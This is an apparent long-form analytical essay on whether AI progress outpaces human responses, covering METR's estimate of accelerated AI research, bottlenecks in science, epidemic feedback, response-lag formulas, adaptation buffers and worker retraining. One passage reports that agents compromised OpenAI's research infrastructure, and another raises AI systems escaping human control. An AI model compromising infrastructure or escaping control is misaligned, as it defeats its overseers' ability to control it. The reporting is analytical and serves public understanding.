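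The estimate has a wide margin of error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the increase on the index as 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

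Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions matter most for the question of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

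When overall progress doubles, researchers' productivity may have risen by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to find out how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The first step splits the yearly rate of progress into $c$, the contribution from growth in training computation, and $g$, the contribution from better algorithms. If $c$ stays the same and the total doubles, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from $g$ to $c + 2g$, which is $2 + c/g$ times as much. That is 2.5 times if computation contributes half as much as algorithms, and three times if they contribute equally. Cotra's estimate is also 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's figure is uncertain.

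The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they need for experiments. Cotra assumes the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, in which a ninefold increase in labour only triples the rate of algorithmic progress. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff are similar, at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

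If Cotra is right, overall progress has doubled even though bottlenecks have absorbed most of the gain. This result depends on the assumed elasticity. If labour and experiments combined as in Amdahl's law, with equal weights, extra labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress.

METR's estimates provide a rough test of that stricter assumption. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone raised the overall pace 1.7-fold. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally, algorithms would then have to be improving 2.4 times as fast as before. That is above the limit, which is evidence against a severe shortage of computing power for experiments. The same calculation using the estimate that includes other companies' models gives 1.6 times, which is below the limit and therefore compatible with such a shortage.

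This year's evidence has gone against people who expected AI to speed up research only slightly. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for 2026. Cotra now thinks that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up causes the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that AI will keep taking over the parts of the work that are still slow. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

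### More ideas than scientists can test

AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers. Other scientists often have to grow cells, build equipment or wait for patients, so bottlenecks should be more severe for them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that saving makes the same work about 1.2 times faster.

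About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Checking AI's output also takes up some of the time it saves. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time on checking.

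The effort needed to check a result depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system, which helps explain why AI has changed mathematics so much faster than drug discovery. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, and that the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

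A backlog of untested ideas can grow even when discovery is speeding up, because scientists may run more tests than before and still not keep up with new ideas. A laboratory with time for ten experiments may also do better choosing from a hundred ideas than from twenty, if it can tell which are promising. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, but was optimistic that AI could help rank them. But about half the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so the longer list may contain many minor ideas.

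The survey also relies on the impressions of people recruited through online panels, in which heavy AI users may be overrepresented. Records of use avoid part of this problem. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Gains in those tasks may do little for discovery if other essential tasks stay slow. Even so, 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

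### When the scarce input is a safeguard

Slow experiments weaken a rate-mismatch argument about new weapons as much as they weaken hopes of new medicines, since both need laboratory work. But a slow input strengthens the argument when that input is what protects people.

Suppose a company's safety checks can just keep up with the software it writes. AI then makes 90% of the writing and half of the checking instantaneous. Writing becomes ten times faster but checking only twice as fast, so the company can check only a fifth of what it writes. If it must check everything before release, it can release only twice as much as before, which limits the harm. If it can skip the checks, it can release everything, with four-fifths unchecked. A slow safeguard therefore limits the danger only when nobody can bypass it. A regulator must approve medicines, but in many other fields human review is both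 scarce and optional.

The same imbalance could arise in AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, won't speed up as much as progress in other abilities. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace. METR's assessment might have provided some evidence by checking how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that planned check before METR had reached a conclusion.

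Two restrictions at OpenAI had different effects, depending on whether researchers could work around them. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a training service, then restored it with strict limits. Computing power devoted to reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted only its Astra model, which showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%, but researchers moved other projects onto the idle machines, making up for about 85% of the drop. The second restriction may still have achieved its purpose if the danger came from Astra alone, but it did little to slow OpenAI's research overall, at least as measured by the computing power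 in use.

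## Adaptive responses: when the slow side speeds up

When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, researchers found other uses for most of the idle machines within a week. People respond to dangers as well as to obstacles like this one. A rate-mismatch argument depends on the assumption that they respond to a danger slowly, and that they stay slow as it grows. Malthus's forecast is the standard counterexample to that assumption, though the details are less tidy than in the usual account.

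### What happened to Malthus's two lines

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus used the example of a world of one billion people, close to the actual population in 1798. Doubling every 25 years, they would have numbered 512 billion by 2023, with food for only 10 billion. The actual number was about 8.1 billion. Malthus never expected the population to reach 512 billion, but his theory did not allow for it to fall so far short while people ate better and better.

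Food output did not grow in a straight line. Wheat and barley yields in England stayed at about 0.6 tonnes per hectare for centuries, according to Our World in Data's *Rising yields, falling hunger*. They began to climb in the 17th century, before Malthus wrote, and are now about ten times as high. Worldwide, cereal production grew 3.5-fold between 1961 and 2023, while population grew 2.6-fold. Our World in Data's *Global cereal production has grown much faster than population* attributes most of the increase in cereal production to higher yields.

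These figures can be roughly compared with Malthus's line. If food output per person was the same in 1961 as in 1798, total output had tripled by 1961, to less than half of what his line allowed. By 2023 it was almost eleven times its 1798 level, slightly above the line. Between 1961 and 2023, output rose about three times as fast as Malthus thought conceivable.

Malthus included adaptive responses in his argument. When food ran short, he wrote, couples put off marriage, labour became cheap, and farmers hired more workers to plough new land and manure the old. Once life was comfortable again, people married earlier and the cycle restarted. His mistake was to assume that these responses could only return people to where they had started.

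Births fell too. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports a drop from an average of about 5 per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today. This was probably not a response to scarcity, since food per person was rising. Scientific American's *Are Malthus's Predicted 1798 Food Shortages Coming True?* credits public health, contraception and the growth of cities. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that none of the usual explanations fits, because births have dropped most outside the rich countries and among women with little money or schooling. They conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none.

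So a fast trend can end for reasons unrelated to the danger it poses, and experts may still disagree about those reasons decades later. Births also kept falling after the danger had passed. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think humanity is probably now below the replacement rate, and Geruso and Spears find no rebound in places where lifetime births per woman have fallen low.

### Epidemics that people slow down

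Epidemics are a better test of the independence premise because the threat changes how people behave. In the textbook model, infections grow exponentially until enough people are immune. If each case at first infects three others, infections keep rising until two-thirds of the population have caught the disease.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, added the assumption that people avoid each other when daily deaths are high:

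$$\text{new infections per day} = \frac{\beta S I}{1 + (\delta/\delta_c)^k}.$$

Here $S$ and $I$ are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, and $\beta$ is the rate of transmission when nobody takes precautions. The number of deaths per day is $\delta$, people have halved transmission when it reaches $\delta_c$, and $k$ sets how sharply they react. Let $R_0$ be the number of people each case infects at the start. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, growth stops when the denominator equals $R_0$, so deaths level off at

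$$\delta = \delta_c\,(R_0 - 1)^{1/k}.$$

In a region of ten million people with $R_0 = 3$, $\delta_c = 50$ and $k = 2$, deaths level off at about 71 a day. If the disease kills one in a hundred of those infected, that means 7,100 infections a day. At that pace it would take more than two and a half years to infect two-thirds of the region, so caution stops the exponential growth long before immunity would.

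Something like this happened with COVID-19. *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (Atkeson and Kissler, 2024) reports that total US deaths grew roughly linearly for four years, faster in the first two, with hardly any exponential phase at the start. By December 2020, only about 11.5% of Americans had caught the virus. Other countries saw much the same pattern. *Four Stylized Facts About COVID-19* (Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha, 2024) found that the growth rate of deaths fell rapidly worldwide during the first 30 days of the epidemic and then fluctuated around zero.

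The strength of the response surprised epidemiologists. A prominent 2006 study of pandemic influenza had concluded that vaccines would have almost no effect if vaccination began more than 120 days after the first case worldwide. Americans delayed COVID-19 infections for about a year. Atkeson and Kissler estimated the benefit of that delay using a model in which people react to daily deaths.

| Scenario | US deaths, February 2020 to February 2024 |
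|---|---|
| Behaviour and vaccines as they were | 1.18 million |
| Same behaviour, no vaccines | 1.98 million |
| Vaccines, but no change in behaviour | 3.35 million |

They estimate that caution and vaccines together saved about 800,000 lives, the difference between the first two rows. They don't claim the two million that the last row would suggest, because in that scenario more than 60,000 people die each day at the peak, and people would surely have reacted to that without any government telling them to.

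The estimates depend on a model that Atkeson and Kissler chose to fit the deaths. To match the later waves, they had to assume that the public's reaction weakened in November 2020 to 35% of its original strength, a weakening they call fatigue. Weitz and colleagues found signs of fatigue in Google's data on people's movements. In most of the 17 states they examined, people began moving around more before deaths peaked.

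Feedback of this kind holds harm at the level people will tolerate, which can be high. More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, and Atkeson and Kissler call the cost of the precautions "tremendous". It would have been badly wrong to extrapolate the first weeks of exponential growth, but also wrong to dismiss the danger because people adapt.

The delay in the response also mattered. Deaths come weeks after infections, and in Weitz and colleagues' simulations longer delays produced larger oscillations, because people both relaxed and became cautious too late. New York City reacted slowly despite clear warnings from Italy a few weeks earlier, and suffered a severe first wave. If infections double every three days, a three-week delay lets an outbreak grow 128-fold.

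### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In March 2020 Imperial College London's COVID-19 team estimated that about 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody changed their behaviour. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue in *Three ways in which pandemic models may perform a pandemic* that Imperial's model may have influenced the pandemic itself. A prediction is self-defeating if people respond to it in ways that stop it from coming true. Harel (2026) argues in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* that this happens because a prediction changes what people believe, and they then act differently to get what they want. The same process can make a prediction come true, as when rumours of a bank's failure start a run on it. Warnings about AI could work either way, by alarming legislators or by convincing investors that the technology is worth funding.

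Self-defeating warnings are hard to evaluate. The US toll of about 1.2 million neither confirms nor refutes Imperial's figure, which was conditional on people carrying on as normal, and they didn't. The Conversation's *A strange paradox* argues more generally that the better people contain a COVID-19 outbreak, the less they learn about how bad it would have been. A forecaster who raised a false alarm can therefore claim to have prevented a disaster, just as one whose warning saved lives can.

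Comparing places that heeded a warning with places that didn't can help show whether the response prevented harm. Before 2000, programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. But countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because Italians were using software that companies elsewhere had repaired.

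It also helps to check the parts of a warning that the response can't change. Imperial's team assumed that the virus would kill about 0.9% of those it infected in Britain, and Atkeson and Kissler estimate close to 1% for the United States in 2020. That part of the warning was right, whatever the final toll. Similarly, if a warning about AI names a doubling time for some ability, people can check that figure even if new safeguards prevent the harm.

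### How far behind a late response falls

A response can grow as fast as the threat and still be late. In the simplest model, the threat doubles every $D$ months and the response always matches the threat as it stood $L$ months ago. $L$ is the response lag. During that time the threat doubles $L/D$ times, so

$$\frac{\text{threat}}{\text{response}} = 2^{L/D}.$$

| Doubling time of the threat | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
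|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 10 | about 100 |

The lower rows use METR's original and latest doubling times for the length of task that AI can complete. In the formula, the ratio of threat to response stays constant over time. With a 24-month lag and a seven-month doubling time, the threat is always 11 times as large as the response. But if growth speeds up and the lag stays the same, the ratio rises steeply, from 11 with METR's original doubling time to about 100 with its latest.

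The absolute gap between threat and response keeps growing. With a doubling time of 12 months and a lag of 24 months, the response is 4 units when the threat is 16, and 8 a year later when the threat is 32. The ratio is still 4, but the gap has grown from 12 to 24. So the conclusion depends on how harm relates to the ratio and the gap.

- If harm follows the *ratio*, it stays constant. The share of junk mail that gets past a filter might behave this way, if it depends on how far the spammers' methods are ahead of the filter's.
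- If harm follows the *difference*, it grows exponentially. When inspectors can check only as many products as factories made two years ago, the number of unchecked products doubles as often as production does.
- If harm begins at a *fixed threshold*, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known virus, people are exposed for $L$ months, however fast AI improves.

Fast growth still makes fixed thresholds more dangerous, because AI passes more of them before the response to the first is ready. If each doubling brought one new danger and society took 24 months to respond to each, it would face three or four unaddressed dangers at once with the seven-month doubling time, and six or seven with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

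People who say the gap is widening and people who say it is steady may be describing the same lag in different units. A constant ratio in hours of human work is a constant difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 24-month lag is 28 points at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

Measuring the lag also tests the slowness premise. A lag that stays the same for years means the response is growing as fast as the threat, whereas a response that grows only linearly falls almost a month further behind every month. In the first section's worked example, the response is 14 months behind the threat after five years and 25 months behind after six.

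The formula depends only on the ratio of lag to doubling time, so slowing the threat works as well as speeding up the response. With a 24-month lag, stretching the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven cuts the factor from about 100 to 11. Shortening the lag to about a year has almost the same effect. Amodei proposes slowing the threat in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators with employee-level access to AI companies, shared safety standards among the leading ones, and international agreements on the most dangerous capabilities. In SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim supports the evaluators but doubts that competing companies or governments will hold themselves back for long, because collective restraint, unlike outside inspection, has to work against a market that rewards speed.

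### Adapting to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for working on the response. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while taking the capability's existence and spread as given. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can *avoid* some attacks by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can *defend* against the rest by training staff and restricting who may open the files. It can prepare a *remedy* by keeping false documents among the real ones, which makes stolen files less useful to a buyer.

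Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, and then carries it out and measures whether it worked. The response lag is the time this cycle takes, and learning of the danger may be the quick part. They note that measures against smoking took decades to put into practice after people widely understood the harm. They offer their examples as illustrations, without making claims about their merits, so the paper shows that adaptation is possible but not that it will be fast enough.

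Part of their case is that controlling the technology gets harder as it becomes cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. The policy researcher Helen Toner builds a strategy on this trend in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The most advanced model of the day gets more expensive to train, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments can't keep a fixed ability away from terrorists indefinitely without ever more intrusive surveillance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear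 weapons, whose control was enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium.

Toner's alternative is to use the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide spread, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, people know what criminals will soon be able to do. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or prepare hospitals for cyberattacks. (Toner offers these as sketches and disclaims expertise in either field.)

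If work on the response begins when the ability first appears and the buffer lasts $B$ months, people are exposed for $L - B$ months, or not at all if the buffer is at least as long as the lag $L$. For example, a response that takes two years leaves no exposure if the buffer is also two years, but 15 months if the buffer is nine months. The best downloadable models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so many responses will have to take much less than two years or begin before the ability appears.

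Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends, by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by delaying the open release of risky models. Companies already test how much their models help people make biological weapons. Based on these tests, Toner thought the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun.

Defenders can also use AI, as they do to find and repair flaws in software. This is the strongest reason to doubt the independence premise in AI's case, because each advance that increases the threat also improves the response. Defenders can even gain a lead if they get the best models before attackers do. But they still have to put those models to use, and a hospital may take years to replace software that an AI could repair in an afternoon.

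### Where adaptation falls short

The lag formula assumes that the response follows the threat smoothly, but many responses arrive in steps. Suppose officials revise a safety rule every 24 months and each revision takes 12 months to prepare. The rule is a year out of date when it takes effect and three years out of date just before the next revision. If the threat doubles every seven months, it is between 3 and 35 times what the rule was written for. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the range is from 10 to about 1,000 times. Using the average lag of two years would therefore understate the gap just before each revision.

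Steps can also lead us to underestimate a response. Until December 2020, no Americans had been vaccinated against COVID-19 outside trials, and extrapolating that record would have predicted no response. Anyone following the laboratories' work would have seen that one was under way.

A late response can't undo some harm. Bernardi and colleagues warn of damage that becomes permanent if left unchecked even for a while. Their example is labour-market disruption that leads to mass discontent and an unstable society, which would be harder to repair than the initial job losses. If AI systems permanently escaped human control, people might not get a second chance to contain them. Toner therefore limits the argument for buffers to misuse by people, since humanity has long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than itself.

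Knowing when to act is also difficult. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission on the motor car worried mostly about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. When traffic, accidents and pollution became the obvious problems, people had already built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse where possible.

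An adaptation buffer gets around part of this dilemma, because researchers can test a leading model for dangerous abilities before many people depend on it. But such tests won't reveal effects that appear only after wide use, such as what happens to a profession once most of its members rely on AI, or how hard it would then be to go back.

Society has often adapted to threats because somebody took a warning seriously, which weakens the argument that its record of adapting shows warnings are overblown. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, weeks before the United States reported its first death from the disease. Had the company waited for deaths to justify the work, the vaccine would have come later, and Atkeson and Kissler attribute most of its value to reaching people before their first infection. They also doubt that the public will respond the same way next time. Precautions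 against mpox seem to have followed a different and more persistent pattern, and they warn that the experience of COVID-19 may change how people react to epidemics for a generation or more.

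## Workers' retraining against AI progress

Governments usually advise workers whose jobs are at risk to learn another occupation. According to the retraining argument, AI improves too fast for this to work. Suppose an insurance clerk loses a job and starts a two-year course in bookkeeping. AI's time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, would grow about 100-fold before the clerk graduated. If AI could do a day's work unaided at the start of the course, it could do almost five months' work by the end. The new job might disappear before anyone hired the clerk, and a second course would carry the same risk.

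Retraining can be a mistake even if the new job lasts a few years, because courses pay back slowly. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) compared unemployed workers who enrolled in education with similar workers who did not. Those who enrolled earned less while they studied. In the third and fourth years after enrolling, they earned at least $348 a quarter more, about 6%, and after ten years the gain was 13%. At $348 a quarter, someone who gave up $7,000 in wages to study would need about five years to earn it back.

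The growth premise is well supported for office work that a computer can check. METR's tests include no nursing or plumbing, so its time horizons are a poor guide to when AI will reach hands-on jobs. The assumption that the trend will continue is easier to accept here than in most rate-mismatch arguments, because the trend needs to last only through the retraining course and the first few years of the new job.

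Retraining courses take a long time, as the slowness premise holds, but Congress could quickly increase the number of people on them by funding more places. The main US retraining programme, set up by the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), gives about 200,000 people a year vouchers for training, at a cost of $500 million (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*). Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace one in 11 workers, or roughly 15 million Americans (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). At its present size, the programme would need 75 years to train them all. But their vouchers would cost $37.5 billion, about what the government spends on Pell grants for college students in 18 months.

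AI may also help workers learn faster, which would weaken the premise that retraining speed is independent of AI progress. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot helped inexperienced customer-service agents catch up with experienced ones. But such a tool also makes the experience trainees gain less valuable to employers.

More training could even speed up automation. In an article from the business school UNC Kenan-Flagler, Emadi compares this effect to the way widening a road attracts more traffic. When workers leave a threatened occupation to retrain, employers have to pay more to keep the rest, which gives them a stronger reason to automate.

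### Two older races

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz described a slower contest in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). In their account, new technology raises the demand for educated workers while schools and colleges raise the supply, and the pay gap between graduates and others shows which is ahead:

$$\text{yearly growth of the pay gap} = \frac{g_D - g_S}{\sigma}.$$

Here $g_D$ and $g_S$ are the growth rates of demand for graduates and of their supply, both relative to other workers, and $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. Goldin and Katz put $\sigma$ at about 1.6. From 1960 to 1980, US supply and demand both grew by nearly 4% a year, and the gap hardly changed. From 1980 to 2005, technology did not speed up, and demand grew by 3.5% a year, but education slowed down and supply grew by only 2%, so the gap widened by 0.9% a year.

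Education can therefore grow exponentially and keep pace with technology for decades. It has done so mainly because more young people went to college and gradually replaced less educated workers who retired. That takes a generation and does little for a 45-year-old clerk. The idea of a race between education and technology also assumes that technology increases the demand for graduates. If AI is best at the work graduates do, more years of college may not help.

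In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race in which machines take over existing tasks while people create new ones that, at first, only people can do. If both happen at the same rate, workers keep a steady share of national income. In the model, automation also encourages the creation of new tasks, because it makes labour cheaper relative to machines and so makes it more profitable to invent new work for people.

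New work has historically been plentiful but slow to arrive. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. If the change was steady, the professions of 1940 lost a little over 1% of their remaining share of employment each year. Automation may recently have displaced work faster than new work appeared. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* cites an estimate that labour's share of US income fell to just under 60% in 2022, its lowest since the Great Depression, though economists also attribute the fall to other causes, such as the market power of large firms.

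In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that new tasks will protect workers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that can do everything people can. They break jobs down into elementary steps. Writing prompts for AI, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of reading, judging and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before. An AI that had mastered every elementary step could do a new job on the day someone invented it.

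### From ability to job losses

A bookkeeper's prospects depend on when employers stop hiring bookkeepers, which may be long after AI can keep books. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this delay will last decades. Better AI methods have to become usable products, and firms have to adopt those products and then reorganise around them.

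Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factories gained only when their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each may have to learn separately, and because mistakes in real work can have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to limit how fast the cars learned from real roads, whereas a program could master chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

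Forty per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison does not account for how many hours people use each technology. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that a quarter of US workplaces now use AI, but the survey also leaves out the amount of use, counting even slight use in any business function. Adoption in the survey is still 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

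Forty years is probably too long for office work. An insurer doesn't have to rebuild its offices to use AI, and AI can help with some of the reorganisation. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still defends the slow-diffusion view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically.

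The clerk's bookkeeping course takes two years and repays its cost in another five, so it pays off only if bookkeeping jobs last at least seven years. If AI can do the job by the time the clerk graduates, job losses must come at least five years after AI gains that ability. The delay of decades that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be more than long enough. If the delay is only two years, the course pays off only if AI takes at least five years from the start of the course to learn bookkeeping.

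Slow adoption doesn't guarantee gradual job losses. According to Lichtenberg's account of research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs, companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so employment can look secure for years and then drop suddenly. The first American cash machine opened in 1969, but the number of bank tellers kept rising for decades, partly because cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more of them. The number fell steeply only after about 2010, as customers took up mobile banking.

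### What retraining has achieved

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on retraining people from occupations that AI could affect. Using WIOA training records from 2012 to 2023, the study matched each of about 108,000 trainees with a similar person who had received only help finding a job. The two people in each pair left the programme in the same year and had worked in the same broad type of occupation, in jobs with similar exposure to AI, meaning the extent to which AI could do their tasks. The most exposed group included customer-service agents, cashiers and office clerks.

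In the three quarters after training, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (roughly 14%) more a quarter than matched comparison workers. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. Those who trained for AI-intensive work gained only about $1,040, which suggests that moving away from AI was the better choice. In a revised version of the study, with data to 2024, the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because they moved into less exposed occupations.

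These results count against the claim that exposed workers can't retrain, but they don't test whether AI advances faster than workers can retrain. Most of the trainees changed jobs before AI could do much of their work, and nine months is too short to see whether AI later reached their new jobs. The matching also can't rule out that people who chose training were more determined than those who didn't, although the two groups had similar earnings beforehand.

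Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the same programme. They scored 23 million periods of participation from −1 to 1, giving equal weight to changes in pay and to whether the person moved to less routine work. The median score was 0.01, where zero means no change. About 45% of participants returned to their old industry and 27% to the same occupation.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5% of the participants Jacobs and Canedy studied had received any retraining, so their results mostly describe people who got less intensive help. They also measured exposure to older kinds of automation, and someone who leaves routine work may move toward work that AI does well. Their figures probably overstate the programme's benefits because they exclude people who had not found work.

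Jacobs and Canedy also note that past randomised trials of government training found no significant improvement in jobs or pay. These trials deserve more weight than a matched comparison because they assign training by chance, though they are old. Courses designed with employers do better. Apprenticeships had the highest success rate in Jacobs and Canedy's data, but they made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24. Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular industries, and found earnings gains of more than 10%.

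The timing of layoffs may matter as much as the retraining course. Hyman and colleagues found that most of the benefit from retraining came in recent years, when employers were short of workers. If companies wait for a recession to replace people with AI, retraining will help least when most people need it. But an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce, so the effect of timing is far from settled.

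*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce have above-median capacity to handle a job change, leaving nearly 11 million who don't. Older workers may find changing jobs hardest. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that those aged 35 and over are suffering the most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

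### The labour market in late 2026

Call centres were among the first workplaces where AI could do much of the job. Their worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after not falling once since 2009. The decline is still small compared with the 180-fold growth in AI's time horizon between March 2023 and February 2026.

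AI may be moving some of this work abroad as well as replacing it. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune in May that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI handles the language. But Revelio Labs finds that call centres in middle-income countries have also stalled or shrunk, while other office work there has kept growing.

Better jobs exist in those countries, but few call-centre workers reach them. Of those who change jobs, 10.8% go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half move to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These jobs are also fairly exposed to AI, so some of these workers may soon have to move again.

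AI's effect on jobs is hard to see in the United States as a whole. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reports. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Monthly layoffs blamed on AI have not grown steadily either. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a record 38,579 in May and fell to 1,265 in October.

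Layoff counts miss people whom companies never hire. Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's figure leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and that in June Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. However, Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its normal trend would imply. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

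*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The study's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised jobs was 3% to 8% below its recent average. This hurts retraining, because a newly qualified bookkeeper of 45 needs the same junior vacancies as a new graduate.

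### Why low unemployment can't settle the question

Anthropic's researchers saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market as of July, according to Fortune. The company's chief executive, Amodei, still expects large and lasting job losses. The two views are compatible because his forecast is about more capable systems than today's.

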